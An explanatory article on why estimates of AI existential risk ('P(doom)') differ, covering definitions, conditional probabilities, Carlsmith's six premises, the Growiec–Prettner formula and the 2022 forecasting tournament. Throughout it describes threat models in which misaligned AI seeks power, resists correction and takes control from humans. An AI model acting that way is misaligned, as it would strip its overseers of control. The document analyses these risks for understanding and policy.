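# Why estimates of AI catastrophe differ: the chance of doom given AGI, the chance of alignment and the pace of a takeover

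## What a probability of doom measures

P(doom) is AI researchers' shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The term reached the general public in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training models at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, publicly agreed and said he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade." Maxwell (2026) quoted his whole post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* and noted that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low. He was concerned about their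 successors, for which he said Anthropic had no safety plan yet and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at both companies backed it and a Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Some people took Hubinger's figure for a blunder, and others took it for marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) explains that leading figures in AI had quoted such numbers for years. Almost nobody outside a lab would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but inside one, according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

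Hubinger's figure is in fact clearer than most, because he named an event and a deadline. Many published figures come with neither.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Writers define AGI differently, so each forecast depends on the definition its author uses. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every relevant domain. A person's timeline is their probability distribution over when AGI will arrive, and takeoff speed is how fast AI advances from AGI to superintelligence.

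An AI is aligned if its goals are in line with what humans intend. A weak system can seem aligned because people watch it and correct it. Strong alignment, the subject of Hubinger's post, is harder because the goals must stay in line even when the AI is far more capable than its overseers and nobody can check it. If alignment fails, the outcome that researchers fear most is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the future that humans cannot win back, whether or not humans die. Existential catastrophe is a broader category that covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including losses that humans inflict on one another with AI's help.

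The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "P(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI risk. The term remained insider slang until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn publicly about AI.

### A degree of belief

A P(doom) is a credence, a number for how strongly a person believes something, and not a frequency calculated from past AI catastrophes. The software engineer Jake Gold argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that this makes the numbers misleading. In his view, journalists who hear "10%" from Hubinger, a head of alignment science, assume it is an expert estimate, but no field has a record of predicting such events. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic, by contrast, had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms to work from. Gold thinks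 Hubinger had neither data nor a model and could have given the warning without the number.

Probabilities of doom are mostly guesses, and the people who give them tend to agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the remark next to Hinton's own guess of 10% to 20%. Even superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions about world events, have no record on a question like this one.

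Gold's remedy loses information, though. Someone could honestly write "AI could kill all humans" whether they put the chance at one in a million or one in two, while ">10%" rules out the first. The number is a fairly good guide to what Hubinger believes but a poor measure of the actual risk, and readers go wrong when they treat it as a measurement. Gold also objected that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than a decade of professional experience. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton, who has been in the field for decades, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". His support weakens Gold's objection somewhat, although a long career in neural networks doesn't show that someone can forecast extinctions either.

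### Which event

*My views on "doom"*, a short post by Paul Christiano, clearly shows how much the choice of event matters. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, published it in April 2023 after people misinterpreted figures he had quoted on a podcast. The post gives a separate probability for each thing "doom" might mean. It defines "powerful AI" as AI good enough to make human labor obsolete, and "most humans" as more than half. In September 2026, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor.

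| Event | Christiano's probability, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from a takeover or otherwise | 20% |
| Any AI takeover, including by AI that earlier AI built | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

All five estimates come from one person on one day, and the largest is about four times the smallest. The 22% is the chance that AI takes over, and the 20% is the chance that most people die. Both happen in 11% of cases. In the other half of the takeover cases, most people survive, chiefly because he thought AI systems might care a little about humans. The other 9 points of the 20% are cases where most people die without a takeover, for instance in a more destructive kind of war. The chance of a takeover,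 mass death or both is therefore 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%. A further 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo, brings the total to 46%.

A newspaper headline in May 2023 gave Christiano's view as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". The nearest figure in his post is 46%, and much of that probability covers outcomes in which most people are still alive.

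None of the five rows is extinction in Hubinger's sense, the death of every human. Forecasters sometimes ask about a much less severe catastrophe, one that kills at least 10% of humanity, which is still more than 800 million people. Anything that kills everyone also kills most people, and anything that kills most people also kills at least a tenth of them, so a consistent person's probabilities cannot fall from the first of these events to the last. Takeover has no fixed place in this order because it could kill no one or everyone. Surveys also ask about different outcomes, and small changes in their wording can shift the answers.

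### By when, and on what condition

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away. Hubinger agreed with him and then gave a figure of 10% for "the next decade", which runs to 2036. The two statements are compatible, because the probability of an event cannot fall as the period gets longer. But a reader who applies the 10% to Coxon's date misstates Hubinger's estimate.

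Christiano mostly used another kind of deadline. His ten years start when powerful AI arrives, whenever that is, so those figures carry a condition: they are probabilities of what follows if somebody builds it. Probability theory writes this as P(A | B), the probability of A given B, which equals the probability of both divided by the probability of B. The conditional risk of AGI is the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that someone builds AGI. If a catastrophe of this kind cannot happen before AGI exists, then

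P(catastrophe by 2036) = P(AGI by 2036) × P(catastrophe by 2036 | AGI by 2036).

People who give the same 10% probability of doom can hold very different opinions about AI. Someone certain that AGI will arrive by the date in question must put the chance of doom given AGI at 10%. A second person, who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by then, must put that risk at 20%, and a third, who thinks AGI has one chance in four, must put it at 40%. The third person thinks AGI is four times as dangerous as the first does.

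The reverse also happens. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, put his P(doom) at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. Next to Hubinger's ">10%" this looks like a sharp disagreement. If the two men have the same event in mind, they could agree completely: a one-in-five chance that superintelligence arrives and does its damage within the decade would turn Irving's 50% into 10%. (Hubinger gave only a lower bound, so his real figure may be higher.)

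An estimate can also be conditional on what people do about the danger. Christiano's figures allow for the efforts he expected people to make. When asked about a world with no effort to avoid a takeover, he raised his estimate for takeover by human-built systems from 15% to about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent world. It is easy to add this kind of condition by accident. Maxwell introduced Hubinger's figure as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post has no such clause. His figure already averages over worlds where safeguards work and worlds where they fail, and the risk without safeguards would presumably be higher.

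### Whose opinion

Hinton has given two figures for the same risk. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said he personally put the existential threat above 50%, but did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10% to 20%. Forecasters call the first kind of number an independent impression and the second an all-things-considered view.

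Adjusting an estimate toward those of respected colleagues can change it a lot. Suppose a person puts the probability of doom at 60%, and three colleagues she respects put it at 1%, 2% and 5%. If she gives all four estimates equal weight, hers falls to 17%, even though her own reading of the evidence has not changed.

A government that wants one estimate to act on should prefer the figure adjusted for colleagues' views, provided that the colleagues know as much as the speaker. Anyone who wants to learn what the speaker's own arguments imply needs the unadjusted figure. Mixing the two is misleading when people count how many researchers agree, because if ten researchers have each moved toward the other nine, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hinton, for example, may already have been deferring somewhat to people like Hubinger when he called 10% "not unreasonable".

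People can easily lose the distinction when they quote an estimate. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence, quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" and labels it a personal estimate. News reports more often give the 10% to 20% figure, but for different events. TechSpot reported it as the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans, while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reported it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. Hinton may well have said both on different occasions, but the two events are far from equally likely, at least by Christiano's estimates.

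### What happened to Amodei's 25%

An interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his P(doom) on stage in September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he replied "I really hate that term", then put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and 75% on things going "really, really well". He did not tie either figure to an event, date or condition. The two add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed result and suggests a rough split between good and bad futures more than a forecast of a particular disaster.

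The same Axios article began the shift toward reading the figure as a chance of extinction. It defined P(doom) as specifically the probability that AI "destroys humanity", and readers could easily take that definition as part of Amodei's answer. In TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, the phrase covered badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems" as well as existential risks. Windows Central wrote of a "25 percent chance of AI dooming us all". A year later, in its coverage of the Hubinger dispute, Axios kept Amodei's original words but listed them among figures meant to show that others echoed Hubinger's position, which was about the death of all humans. Scribner, writing for the same outlet on the same day, reported 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome".

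If extinction is one way things could go really badly, Amodei's statement implies that he puts its probability at no more than 25%, and perhaps far lower.

### The range

Published estimates range from below 0.01%, given by Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to 99.99%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Many of the best-known scientists and executives give figures between 5% and 50%, while a smaller group, mostly people who work on AI safety, gives figures above 70%. Many specialists don't accept that AI poses an existential risk at all. When The Conversation asked five experts whether it does, three said no.

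Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Christiano's figure changed by a factor of four depending on which event he was estimating, and the deadline, the condition and the adjustment for other people's views can each change a figure by a similar amount. But LeCun's odds are about 1 to 10,000 and Yampolskiy's are about 10,000 to 1, which differ by a factor of a hundred million. That difference is too large to come from definitions alone, and it remains because the two men expect different things to happen when someone builds AGI.

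## How separate estimates combine into one figure

A total such as LeCun's or Yampolskiy's depends on at least three judgments: when AGI will arrive, how likely it is to end in catastrophe, and how long the catastrophe would take. They combine like this:

P(catastrophe by year T) = Σ f(t) × r × G(T − t), summed over every year t up to T.

Here f(t) is the probability a person assigns to AGI arriving in year t. The conditional risk, r, has no deadline in this formula, so it includes catastrophes that come long after AGI. G(T − t) is the probability that the catastrophe, if one is coming, is complete within the T − t years between AGI's arrival and the deadline. Because nobody knows the arrival year, the formula adds up the risk from each possible year.

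The conditional risk is itself a product:

r = P(AGI is misaligned) × P(it takes control, if misaligned) × P(this is a permanent catastrophe, if it takes control).

This version covers only takeovers by misaligned AI. Catastrophes that humans cause with AI's help would need a separate term. It also simplifies by using the same r for every arrival year. Someone who expects researchers to make steady progress on alignment should use a lower r for 2060 than for 2030.

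### A worked example

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each think there is a 90% chance that AGI arrives in 2040 and a 10% chance that it does not arrive before 2100. Ana puts the chance of misalignment at 60%, the chance that a misaligned AI takes control at 70%, and the chance that such a takeover is a permanent catastrophe at 95%. Her r is therefore about 40%. Ben agrees with her on all three estimates.

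Ana and Ben disagree about how quickly catastrophe would follow AGI. Both think the delay between AGI and the completed catastrophe follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of completion is the same every year until it happens. If the median delay is m years, the chance of completion within d years is G(d) = 1 − 2^(−d/m). Ana's median is 5 years and Ben's is 400, so for the 60 years from 2040 to 2100, G is 99.98% for Ana and 9.9% for Ben. Ana's risk by 2100 is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9998, or 36%, and Ben's is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.099, or 3.6%.

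Chloe shares Ana's 5-year median but is far more optimistic about alignment and control. She puts the three parts of r at 10%, 21% and 95%, which makes r about 2% and her risk by 2100 about 1.8%.

| | r | Median delay | Risk by 2045 | Risk by 2100 | Risk by 2440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 5 years | 18% | 36% | 36% |
| Ben | 40% | 400 years | 0.3% | 3.6% | 18% |
| Chloe | 2% | 5 years | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

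(The last column leaves out any AGI that people build after 2100.)

Ben thinks AGI is twenty times as dangerous as Chloe does, but the two would seem to agree in a survey about the year 2100, because both would give figures far below Ana's. Good evidence that takeovers happen fast would raise Ben's figure tenfold and barely change Chloe's.

As in Ben's example of 400 years, some real forecasts put much of the risk late. After a forecasting tournament in 2022, the organizers asked 78 superforecasters to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200.

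Spreading out the timeline has a similar effect. If Ana split her 90% evenly between 2040 and 2090, an AGI that arrived in 2090 would have only ten years to complete a catastrophe before the deadline. G for that half would be 75%, and her total would fall from 36% to 31%, even though she would still think AGI was just as dangerous.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to build a figure from parts is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated how likely it is that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered what he called APS systems, which make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. This is a lower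 bar than AGI in one respect, because such a system need not be good at everything.

Each probability in his argument assumes that all the premises before it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
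| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to replace it with theirs. He gives 80% to the next step because he thinks planning and strategic awareness will be useful for many tasks, though he allows that collections of specialized programs might do the same tasks without them. He is torn on alignment. Full alignment is very difficult because developers choose systems by how they behave and do not directly control what the systems aim at. But selecting strongly against bad behavior in training might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many failures before deployment.

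He gives the fourth premise a higher probability than the third because it assumes the third is true. If dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive, some careless company or government will probably use one. One of his main reasons for not giving the fourth premise an even higher probability is that warning shots, which are harmful but survivable accidents, could prompt stronger precautions. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far less severe than the end of human control.

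Carlsmith's first premise corresponds to the timeline in the general formula, summed up to 2070. The other five premises multiply to 7.9%, which combines r and G because the whole catastrophe must be complete by 2070. Carlsmith notes that his figure would be higher if the deadline were later or if he assumed that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

He calls the estimate unstable. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the combined estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

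The note gives no new figures for the premises, but a change of that size doesn't require a large change to any of them. Moving the two 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 90% and the two 40% figures to 46% raises the total from 5.1% to 10.2%. Small disagreements can also cancel out. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah estimated the probability of each premise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got a total of 3%, which he then revised to about 4%. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the main difference was his greater optimism about possible remedies, and that it was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

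### Whether long chains bias the answer

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, given him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied the six chances together. By the following spring Trump had cleared four of the six. Prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of clearing the other two, while Silver's method implied 25%.

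Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, used this as his main example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who multiply stages tend to make three mistakes. They judge a late stage by what they believe today instead of asking what else would be true if every earlier stage had already happened. They forget that the outcome could come about in other ways. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so the total shrinks with every added stage. If six stages each have a 95% chance, the outcome has a 74% chance, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage will put it at 26% at most.

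The estimates for individual stages can be wrong even when the total is right. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, allows that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. Silver's error was more likely in the last two stages. If 1.6% was right overall (the product of six 50% chances) and 74% was right for the last two stages together, Trump's chance of getting through the first four was about 2%. Silver's figures had put it at 6%.

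Carlsmith acknowledged this objection in his report, accepting that readers may not update enough on earlier premises and that a longer list of premises may lower the final estimate. He also agreed that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He therefore treated the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

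His main reply was that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he reduced the six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is weak reassurance, because he already knew his six-premise answer and, as he admits, was used to thinking in those terms.

Yudkowsky had also singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had considered other routes to success and found them much less likely. Before anyone called the method a fallacy, he wanted to see more examples of people using it and to know whether it had helped them. A veteran of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

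Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, though critics are right about how people misuse the method. The number of premises alone is not enough to tell whether an estimate is too low. Each probability should still seem right when its conditions are assumed to be true. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, assumes that power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and that people deployed it despite any earlier warnings. Someone who carefully imagines that world might well give humanity worse odds than the 60% chance of recovery in his report.

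In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows how much the links between stages can matter. He examines a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity has four layers of protection. AI progress may stall for technical reasons, people may ban dangerous research, powerful AI may turn out aligned, or people may detect and disable misaligned AI systems. Doom requires all four to fail. Someone with no information might give each layer a 50% chance of working, which makes the chance of doom 6.25%.

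But the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which only works if the other AI is aligned. If half of the possible oversight methods rely on other AI, those methods are useless in the cases where people need them. The chance that oversight fails then rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of doom rises to 9.4%. Grossi adds that a failed ban could also weaken the later layers, because researchers would know less about the AI they eventually had to control.

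Grossi also shows the opposite problem, that there may be layers of protection nobody has thought of. One extra layer with a 50% chance of working halves the original figure to 3.1%, and four such layers cut it to 0.4%. All these figures rest on giving equal probability to whatever options one happens to list, a principle Grossi himself calls controversial. They are useful mainly for showing that the choice of options can affect an estimate as much as the evidence does.

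Nate Soares would instead list the many things that have to go right for humanity to survive, because he thinks catastrophe is the default outcome. The world has to be in a state where someone can use AGI safely, researchers have to solve the technical problem in time, and the organization that builds AGI has to recognize a real solution and act on it. Failure on any one of these could be enough for ruin. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks a framework built around avoiding catastrophe leads people to lower estimates than one built around reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

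The choice of framework can greatly change the answer. Someone who gives every premise a 50% chance will put the probability of doom at 12.5% if doom requires three independent things to happen, but at 87.5% if survival does. Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of survival, but he did so by negating his original premises one at a time, so the new version was bound to give the same result and cannot answer Soares's objection.

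Soares's version has the same weakness as Silver's, in the other direction, since a pessimist can always think of one more thing that has to go right. Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, because a civilization competent enough to meet one of them is more likely to meet the rest. If the three 50% requirements all depended on the same competence, the probability of survival would be 50%, rather than the 12.5% that multiplication gives. He remains pessimistic because he doubts that our civilization is that competent, and his estimate depends much more on this doubt than on the number of requirements he lists.

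### When the factors are uncertain

A person may also be unsure what probability to give a factor. Someone might think that alignment will prove either very easy or nearly impossible, and that more research would move their estimate of the chance that AGI is misaligned to either 1% or 99%. Suppose they are also unsure whether the chance that a misaligned AI takes control is 1% or 99%, and consider both values equally likely for each factor. If the factors are independent, there are four equally likely cases.

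| Chance of misalignment | Chance of taking control | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.99% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The person should put the probability of a takeover at 25%, the average of the four products. They would get the same figure by putting each factor at 50%. But the risk is below 1% in three of the four cases, so the person can correctly say both that the risk is 25% and that it is probably under 1%.

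Suppose the factors move together, so that both are high or both are low. Only the top and bottom rows can happen, and the average rises to 49%. If the factors always moved in opposite directions, the average would fall to 1%. There is some reason to expect the factors in AI risk to move together. For example, an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow is harder both to align and to catch. Multiplying the averages of factors that move together gives too low a figure.

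A single percentage doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it will not, and how much they don't know. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, where the 0 means they report no ignorance. Another who says 25% might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because they have almost no evidence either way and the little they have favors safety by three to one. Policymakers would presumably want to treat those two answers differently, most obviously by funding more research in the second case.

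### Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for essays that could change its estimates of AI risk. Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, argued in the entry *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that most people in the field had handled their uncertainty badly. Bates put the best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, and claimed that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

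The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no sign of aliens. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that AGI would be invented and had no 2070 deadline. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for the first premise, another's for the second and so on, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more.

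This pattern is lopsided because one low answer is enough to make the product small, and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and including another answer of 100% doesn't change the result.

The main dispute was over how to turn 5,000 results into one number. Froolow used the geometric mean of the odds, which converts each probability to odds, multiplies them all, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back to a probability. Ross, commenting on *Dissolving AI Risk*, objected that anyone who has to bet or spend money should use the ordinary average, which was 9.65% for the same results. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of success, and a win pays $80 while a loss costs $20. The ordinary average is 25%, and people who took many such gambles would gain an average of $5 on each. The geometric mean of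 the odds gives about 9%, so people who relied on it would refuse the gamble.

Froolow replied that there are good reasons to use the geometric mean for pooling forecasts from different people. Ross agreed, but said the case is different for a person deciding how to act on their own uncertainty. Ross is right, because in the two-factor example above the geometric mean of the odds is 2.6%, even though a takeover would happen in a quarter of such cases. Froolow eventually conceded that he had no principled reason to prefer either average here, and said his main point was about the spread of results. The drop from 9.65% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average, not from a finding about AI.

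The random draws pair one person's answer about alignment with a different person's answer about control, which removes any correlation between the answers. If people who think alignment is hard also tend to think control is hard, the method produces too many low totals and too few high ones. Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to such correlations. In the two-factor example, assuming independence lowered the average from 49% to 25%.

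It is also unclear what the spread represents, because the survey measured how much 42 people disagree, which need not match the real chance that the world is a safe or dangerous one. Ross made a related point with an urn from which there is a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. One can accurately describe this as a 10% risk, or as equal chances of a 1% risk and a 19% risk. The second description is useful only if someone can find out which of the two risks they face, or can act differently in each case.

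Froolow's practical advice is sounder than the 1.6% figure. If the risk may be either tiny or very large, finding out which is very valuable. The survey results suggested that the most informative question would be whether people could contain a misaligned AI that had begun to acquire power.

### Two routes to catastrophe

Carlsmith's argument and Froolow's survey both follow a single route, on which the AI is misaligned from the start. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner add a second one. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, begin with the chance p₁ that transformative AI arrives, by which they mean AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. Next comes the chance p₂ that it takes over the important decisions, which they think could happen partly because people hand them over to save money and keep up with competitors. After a takeover,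 the AI's goals are misaligned with probability p₃. If they are aligned, there is still a chance p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that it would not correct its goals when circumstances changed or the original goals proved mistaken. Their formula is

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where doom means human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The order differs from the split of r at the start of this section. Here takeover comes before alignment, and a takeover by aligned and corrigible AI leads to enormous prosperity. The formula leaves out disasters that people cause by misusing AI, which the two economists say would make the total risk higher. It also has no separate term for delay, although they note that any estimate needs a time horizon.

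Growiec and Prettner knew of no experts who had estimated all four factors, so they made up values that reproduce well-known totals. They warn readers not to attribute these values to the people who gave the totals. The table shows some of the combinations.

| Kind of view | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| AI certain, takeover unlikely | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
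| AI certain, takeover likely, goals probably good | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Takeover likely, goals uncertain | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| AI unlikely, takeover unlikely | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% |

The top three totals are close together, but they come from very different expectations. Someone with the second view relies on humans staying in charge, while someone with the third expects humans to lose control and thinks this will probably turn out well. A law that kept humans in charge of important decisions would seem essential to someone with the second view but could seem like a harmful delay to someone with the third.

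The second route also limits how much fixing the first reduces the risk. If every probability is 50%, halving the chance of a takeover halves the risk, from 19% to 9%. Halving the chance that the AI starts out misaligned lowers the risk only to 16%, because half of the AI systems that start out aligned and take over still go wrong later.

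## How much depends on when AGI arrives

An early date for AGI can raise a probability of doom by raising G, because more of the danger falls before a deadline such as 2100. It may also raise r, because people have less time to prepare.

Suppose Ana and Ben, who both have an r of 40% but have median delays of 5 and 400 years respectively, were certain that AGI would arrive in 2030. The table shows their risk by 2100 and how it changes if AGI arrives in 2070 instead.

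| Median delay | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2070, r still 40% | AGI in 2070, r down to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | 39% | 20% |
| 400 years | 4.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

If AGI arrives 40 years later, someone who expects a quick catastrophe will estimate almost the same risk by 2100, unless people use the extra time to prepare. Someone who expects a slow catastrophe will estimate less than half as much risk by 2100 even if nobody prepares, but only because the rest of the risk falls after that date.

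Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, disagreed about whether people would use the time well. According to Hadshar, some expected AI safety to keep growing as a field and AI systems to help with the work. Others thought safety research was progressing more slowly than AI itself, in which case it might be even further behind if AGI came later.

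### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on various risks. They gave probabilities for disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and other causes, then refined their forecasts and written explanations in teams over four stages. The organizers offered prizes for good explanations.

The organizers couldn't reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best scored highest. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

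| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100. We would expect the gap to narrow if the groups disagreed partly about timing. The 2030 ratio deserves little weight, though, because few people can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

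People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts in the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole, but that group had only five people. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they predicted one another well, which may only show that they belong to a small community whose members talk a lot.

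Both groups thought AI deserved attention. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, superforecasters and experts each gave AI the largest share. They did not converge on the size of the risk, however. Four months of discussion left the two sides about where they had started, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. (A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute began with an even wider gap, between people who put an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and people who put it at 0.12%.)

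### How much of the gap the timeline explains

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. If the groups disagreed mainly about whether AGI was coming, this assumption should have brought their answers closer together.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | about 9 |
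| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | about 2 |

(The figures in the top row are lower than in the previous table because they cover only people who answered the follow-up survey.)

The assumption narrowed the gap only from a factor of nine to a factor of six. In the same survey, according to Hadshar, the median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts. The experts' figure is about one and a half times the superforecasters', which is also the ratio of nine to six, so the two results agree well.

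If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 20% and changed nothing else, their 0.225% would have risen to about 0.35%. Even if they had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their answer would have been 1%, half the experts' figure, although the experts thought AGI probably would not arrive by then.

Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 made a bigger difference, tripling the superforecasters' figure while barely raising the experts'. The ninefold gap between the two groups is therefore the product of three factors: about 1.5 for whether AGI arrives, 2.6 for how much of the danger comes after 2100, and 2.3 that neither explains.

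The exponential delay from Ana and Ben's example gives a rough idea of what the groups may have had in mind. If AGI arrives in 2070, the superforecasters' two answers fit a median delay of about 85 years and an eventual risk of 4.6%, while the experts' answers fit about 11 years and 7%. On this reading, the groups were fairly close on how dangerous AGI is and differed much more on how long the harm would take to arrive.

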